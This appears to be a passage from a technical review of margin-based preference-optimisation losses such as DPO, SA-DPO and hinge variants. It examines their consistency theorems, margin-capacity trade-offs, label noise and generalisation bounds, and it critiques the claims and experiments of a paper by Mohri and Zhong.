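With the excess loss held at 0.1, a moderate margin halves the limit on the error, and a large one makes the limit useless. But this comparison overstates the benefit of a margin, because every misordered pair adds more to the loss when *m* is larger. For a fixed model that scores 95% of pairs in the correct order with a gap of 5 and the other 5% in the wrong order with a gap of 1, the bound limits the error to 10.4% with no margin, 9.4% with a margin of 1 and 10.5% with a margin of 3.

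### Is the margin necessary?

The derivation also holds without a margin (*m* = 0, the first row of the table), and it gives a useful upper limit on the share of misordered pairs whenever the loss is small. A plain logistic loss of 0.05 means that at most 7.2% of pairs are misordered. *Mind the Gap* warns in its abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is true only if "zero" means no gap between the loss and the lowest loss in the class. In the example behind the theorem, the loss never gets below 0.688.

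Mohri and Zhong also prove consistency without a margin for finite data. They assume that the labels never contradict each other, that some model orders every pair correctly, and that the model class allows the logits to be scaled up. DPO's loss can then go to zero, and the ranking error goes to zero with it. For example, in a set of 1,000 equally weighted pairs, a misordered pair adds at least 0.693/1,000 to the average loss, so if the average is below 0.00069, no pair is misordered. The guarantee covers only the pairs in the set, and real labels do contradict each other, but adding a margin would remove neither restriction.

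The margin also doesn't help with the pair on which the plain losses failed. With ε = 0.01 and *m* = 1, the approximation gap is 0.994, and the bound for the all-zero model is exactly 100%. The negative theorem applies to losses with a margin too, because its proof only needs a loss that is continuous and never increases with the gap, and subtracting a constant from the gap preserves both properties. The new bound is consistent with the theorem only because it has an extra term that can grow to 1.

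Mohri and Zhong also make two assumptions that can't both be true of the same class of models. They write that language models naturally have the weak spot, and elsewhere that these models have unbounded logits and can scale their scores to meet any fixed margin. If one model in the class separates two answers by 0.01 and the class allows scaling, another separates them by 100. The theorem therefore applies to models whose scores are limited, for instance by a cap on the weights, and a large margin harms those models most.

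Chen and colleagues found that DPO training usually stops far short of the optimum. Neither theorem addresses this problem, and a guarantee about near-optimal models is of little use for the models such training produces.

### Margin and capacity

If *K* is the widest gap that a class can produce, the approximation gap is at least

$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(K-m)}{\Phi(-m)}$$

whenever *m* exceeds *K*. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and use it to rank losses. For the hinge loss raised to the power *k*, Φ(*g*) = max(0, 1 − *g*)<sup>k</sup>, it equals (1 − *K*/(1 + *m*))<sup>k</sup>. With *K* = 5 and *m* = 10, the ratio is 0.50 for the logistic loss, 0.30 for the squared hinge and 0.16 for the cubic hinge. On this measure the cubic hinge is best and the logistic loss worst.

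The ordering holds at a given *K* and *m*, but *Mind the Gap* is wrong about what happens as the margin grows. It states that the ratio falls, and falls fastest for the cubic hinge. Under its own formulas, however, the ratio rises towards 1 for all three losses, and at *m* = 100 it is 0.95 for the logistic loss and 0.86 for the cubic hinge. The paper then criticises bounded losses, which level off for badly misordered pairs, because their ratio tends to 1, but the ratio for the polynomial hinges does too. It also groups IPO with the squared hinge, although the theorem does not cover IPO, whose loss rises again beyond its target.

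The ratio covers only pairs in the right order. A steep loss has an advantage on those pairs, but it exaggerates serious errors. In the same example, a pair misordered by 5 counts in the bound as 1.5 errors under the logistic loss and as 3.1 under the cubic hinge.

Mohri and Zhong tested the ordering on Anthropic's dialogues with a margin of 1. They trained for 550 steps using LoRA, which updates a set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and kept that set small to limit capacity. Final ranking accuracy, averaged over five runs, was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge.

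These figures should raise suspicion. According to *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), about 25% to 30% of the labels in this dataset are noisy. If the noisy labels are wrong, a model with perfect judgement would agree with only 70% to 75% of all the labels. The reward model in the RRHF experiments agreed with 68% of held-out labels from the same source. An accuracy of 99.7% is therefore plausible only on training pairs, and it would mean the model had learned the wrong labels along with the right ones.

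The gradient weights with *m* = 1 support the same conclusion. Of the two pairs below, the first is hard but correctly labelled, and the second is easy but has its labels swapped.

| Loss | Hard pair, gap 0.5 | Mislabelled pair, gap −3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| Squared hinge | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Cubic hinge | 6.75 | 75 | 11.1 |

Under the cubic hinge, one wrong label can outweigh eleven hard pairs. Mohri and Zhong mention that bounded losses may be more robust to label noise, but their ordering does not account for it.

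### SA-DPO: a margin from semantic distance

A fixed margin asks for the same gap between two paraphrases as between a correct answer and nonsense. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to the distance between the answers:

$$L_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l) - \tau\,d(y_w,y_l)\bigr).$$

Here *s* is DPO's implicit reward, and *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent their meaning. The main experiments use τ = 3.4, so a similarity of 0.95 gives a margin of 0.17 and a similarity of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.36.

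How much two answers differ in meaning is a rough guide to how much they differ in quality. RM-Distiller gives an example of two almost identical Python answers, one recommending `L[0]` and the other `L[-1]`. Only one was right, but SA-DPO would probably give the pair a tiny margin. Mohri and Zhong suggest edit distance for code so that small syntax errors count for less than complete fabrications, though a small syntax error can still stop a program from running. They also suggest using the gap between a teacher's rewards for the two answers, which measures quality directly and turns the method into distillation with a target margin.

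The supporting theorem applies to a slightly different loss, which divides each pair's term by Φ(−τ*d*). At a score gap of zero, SA-DPO gives a weight of 0.54 to the similar pair described above and 0.80 to the dissimilar pair. The theorem's loss gives them weights of 0.69 and 0.50, so the similar pair counts for more.

Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller preference dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They split the test pairs at the median semantic distance. The table shows ranking accuracy averaged over five runs.

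| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO's 11-point lead over DPO on the most similar pairs accounts for its entire advantage within the more similar half of the test pairs. If the most similar pairs are 20% of all test pairs, they make up 40% of that half, and the averages imply that DPO ordered 80.0% of the half's other pairs correctly and SA-DPO only 75.7%. If they are instead 20% of that half, the two methods are about level on the other pairs.

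DPO and SA-DPO differ least on pairs with similar answers, because DPO has no added margin and SA-DPO's margin shrinks towards zero as the answers become more alike. "Relaxing" the margin might explain a gain over SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair, but it can't explain a gain over DPO, because SA-DPO's margin is never smaller than DPO's.

### The synonym test and the missing β

Mohri and Zhong also built a test from 100 pairs of answers with the same meaning. They report that DPO "stalled" while SA-DPO converged.

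| Method | Final loss | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | 1.70 |
| SA-DPO | 0.003 | 6.32 |

The paper's explanation is that DPO had to invent a preference to satisfy a margin, but DPO has no margin here. The results in the table also count against this explanation. DPO's score gap of 1.70 corresponds to 85% confidence in one of two synonyms, and SA-DPO's gap of 6.32 corresponds to 99.8%, so SA-DPO did worse if the aim is to avoid inventing differences.

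The margin is too small to account for the full 4.6 points. A loss of 0.003 at a gap of 6.32 implies a margin of about 0.5, and late in training, adding a margin to a logistic loss widens the gap by roughly the size of the margin. That leaves about 4 points unexplained.

A difference in β is a more likely cause. The appendix lists β = 1 for SimPO and SA-DPO in the main experiments, but it lists no value for DPO and none for the synonym test. If DPO used the common setting of 0.1, its implicit rewards would have grown much more slowly. β multiplies both the gradient and the gap, so under plain gradient descent a tenfold difference in β makes a hundredfold difference in the gap's initial growth. With β = 0.1, DPO's log-probability gap would also have grown by 17, compared with only 6.3 for SA-DPO, so DPO would not have stalled. This is a guess about an unreported setting, and a rerun with equal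 β would settle it.

The same doubt applies to the main results. Mohri and Zhong chose τ so that SA-DPO's average margin would match SimPO's fixed margin of 0.7. In SimPO's published form, that margin applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas SA-DPO's applies to whole answers. With β = 1, SimPO then requires the preferred answer's typical token to be twice as probable as the rejected one's, while SA-DPO requires only that the odds of the whole answer double. That is a very small margin for answers of a hundred tokens, and it would be surprising if it produced the differences in the table.

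Mohri and Zhong also had the reward model PairRM compare the two Qwen models' answers to 200 conversational prompts. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons with DPO. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the lead is probably real, but the test doesn't show whether the margin or β caused it.

### When comparisons conflict

The negative theorem requires only a single pair. Sixteen years earlier, *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) identified a different obstacle, which arises when several comparisons share items. The paper allows the scores to be any numbers, so limited model capacity does not cause this obstacle.

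Finding the order that violates the fewest weighted preferences is NP-hard. Most convex losses can be minimised efficiently, so they can't be consistent in every case unless P = NP. Duchi and colleagues then studied a low-noise setting, where the right order is easy to find. In this setting, if people prefer A to B and B to C, the net preference for A over C must be at least as large as the other two combined. Convex pairwise losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, can fail even here. They can still fail here if the target margin grows with the strength of the preference, as it does in Llama 2's reward models and ODPO.

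The proof for margins uses the following numbers. Suppose that 25% of all comparisons are between A and B, and A always wins. Another 1% are between B and C, and B always wins. The remaining 74% are between A and C, and A wins about two-thirds of them. The order A, B, C agrees with the majority in every pairing. The table shows the score gaps that minimize each loss.

| Loss | A over B | B over C | A over C |
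|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, m = 0 | 3.26 | −2.47 | 0.79 |
| Logistic, m = 1 | 4.20 | −2.87 | 1.33 |
| Linear with a penalty | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The logistic loss wrongly scores C well above B. It pushes B's score far down because B always loses to A, but C's score stays close to A's because C occasionally beats A. There are too few direct comparisons between B and C to correct the order, and adding a margin widens the gap between them.

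The last row is Duchi and colleagues' proposed remedy, a loss with no margin, logarithm or hinge. It rewards each gap in proportion to the strength of the preference and adds a penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. Each item's score then depends only on its wins minus its losses. They prove that this loss is consistent if the net preferences contain no cycles and these totals agree with the majority in every pairing. A later paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), adds that tractable losses can be consistent given complete preference data.

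The example violates the Bradley-Terry model, which couldn't produce two unanimous pairings. When preferences do follow that model and the class can represent the true scores, the plain logistic loss recovers them exactly, and adding a margin can create a ranking error. Suppose the true scores are 0 for A, −1 for D, −2 for C and −2.2 for B, and that people have compared only A with B, A with D, and D with C. The plain loss recovers all four scores, but a margin of *m* = 1 stretches the gap of 2.2 to 3.10 and each gap of 1 to 1.65. C ends up at −3.30, below B at −3.10, although people would choose C over B 55% of the time. The order reverses because the margin stretches narrow gaps proportionally more than wide ones, so two narrow gaps can add up to more than a gap that was originally wider than their sum.

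This matters mostly for datasets with several answers per prompt. With only one pair per prompt, conflicts arise only indirectly, through the parameters that all prompts share. Differences between annotators also cause problems. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that when annotators fall into types with different preferences, no loss that trains the policy directly is both consistent and sample-efficient, even if every type gives full feedback.

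### From training pairs to new ones

Consistency concerns the loss on the whole distribution of pairs, while a developer has a sample of them and a limited number of training steps. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, follow the score gap of each pair during training. Their theory covers one-token answers and a model in which only the last layer learns. The gap of pair *j* then grows at a rate proportional to

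$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-g_i)\,c_{ij}\,\langle h_i,h_j\rangle,$$

where *N* is the number of training pairs and *h* is the model's internal state after reading a prompt. The number *c* is 2 if two pairs have the same preferred and rejected answers, −2 if the answers are reversed, and 0 if they share none. The formula also holds for a new pair outside the training data. Training improves that pair to the extent that its prompt resembles training prompts with the same preference. A constant target margin would replace σ(−*g*<sub>i</sub>) with σ(*m* − *g*<sub>i</sub>). All gaps are zero at the start, so at that point it would only speed everything up by the same factor.

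Im and Li assume that prompts form *K* pairs of tight clusters, one pair for each concept, such as a personality trait, with *Q* examples in each cluster. If the clusters are narrow enough and overlap little, DPO gives every training pair a positive gap after a finite time, with high probability. The share of new pairs with a gap of zero or less is then at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

For a single concept, this bound falls below 100% only when *Q* reaches about 5.6 billion. There is a tighter version, but the simple bound is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. The qualitative predictions did better. When Llama-2-7B was trained on 1 to 16 personas, score gaps on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more personas.

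These are gaps between implicit rewards, so even a positive one doesn't mean that the policy itself favours the preferred answer.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives a bound for a logistic loss with a separate margin for each pair and a linear reward function. The bound is looser when more pairs express weak preferences. The paper uses this to predict which of two ways of collecting data should generalise better. The method predicted to do better won on RewardBench, on AlpacaEval 2 and in comparisons judged by a reward model, but it had lower accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set.

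In their later paper, Im and Li apply the same kind of analysis to wrong labels, flipping each label at random with probability ε for DPO, IPO and SLiC. For well-separated clusters, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until ε gets near 50%, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones among similar prompts. The amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with no flipped labels, this factor is about 6 when 30% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are.

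The experiments testing this used two behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the internal states for statements that do and don't fit "willingness to make acausal trades" lie 18.3 apart on average, compared with 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first behaviour held up at higher noise rates. Across three Llama models, the one with the widest separation was also the most robust. These patterns appeared with all three losses, although they treat the margin differently. How well the model already separated the two kinds of statement mattered more than the form of the loss.

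A correct ranking does not guarantee that the policy's own answers are good. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds the gap in reward between DPO's policy and the best policy. One part of this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(β*n*), where *n* is the number of training pairs, so a smaller β requires more data. The result assumes that the model can represent the true reward function.
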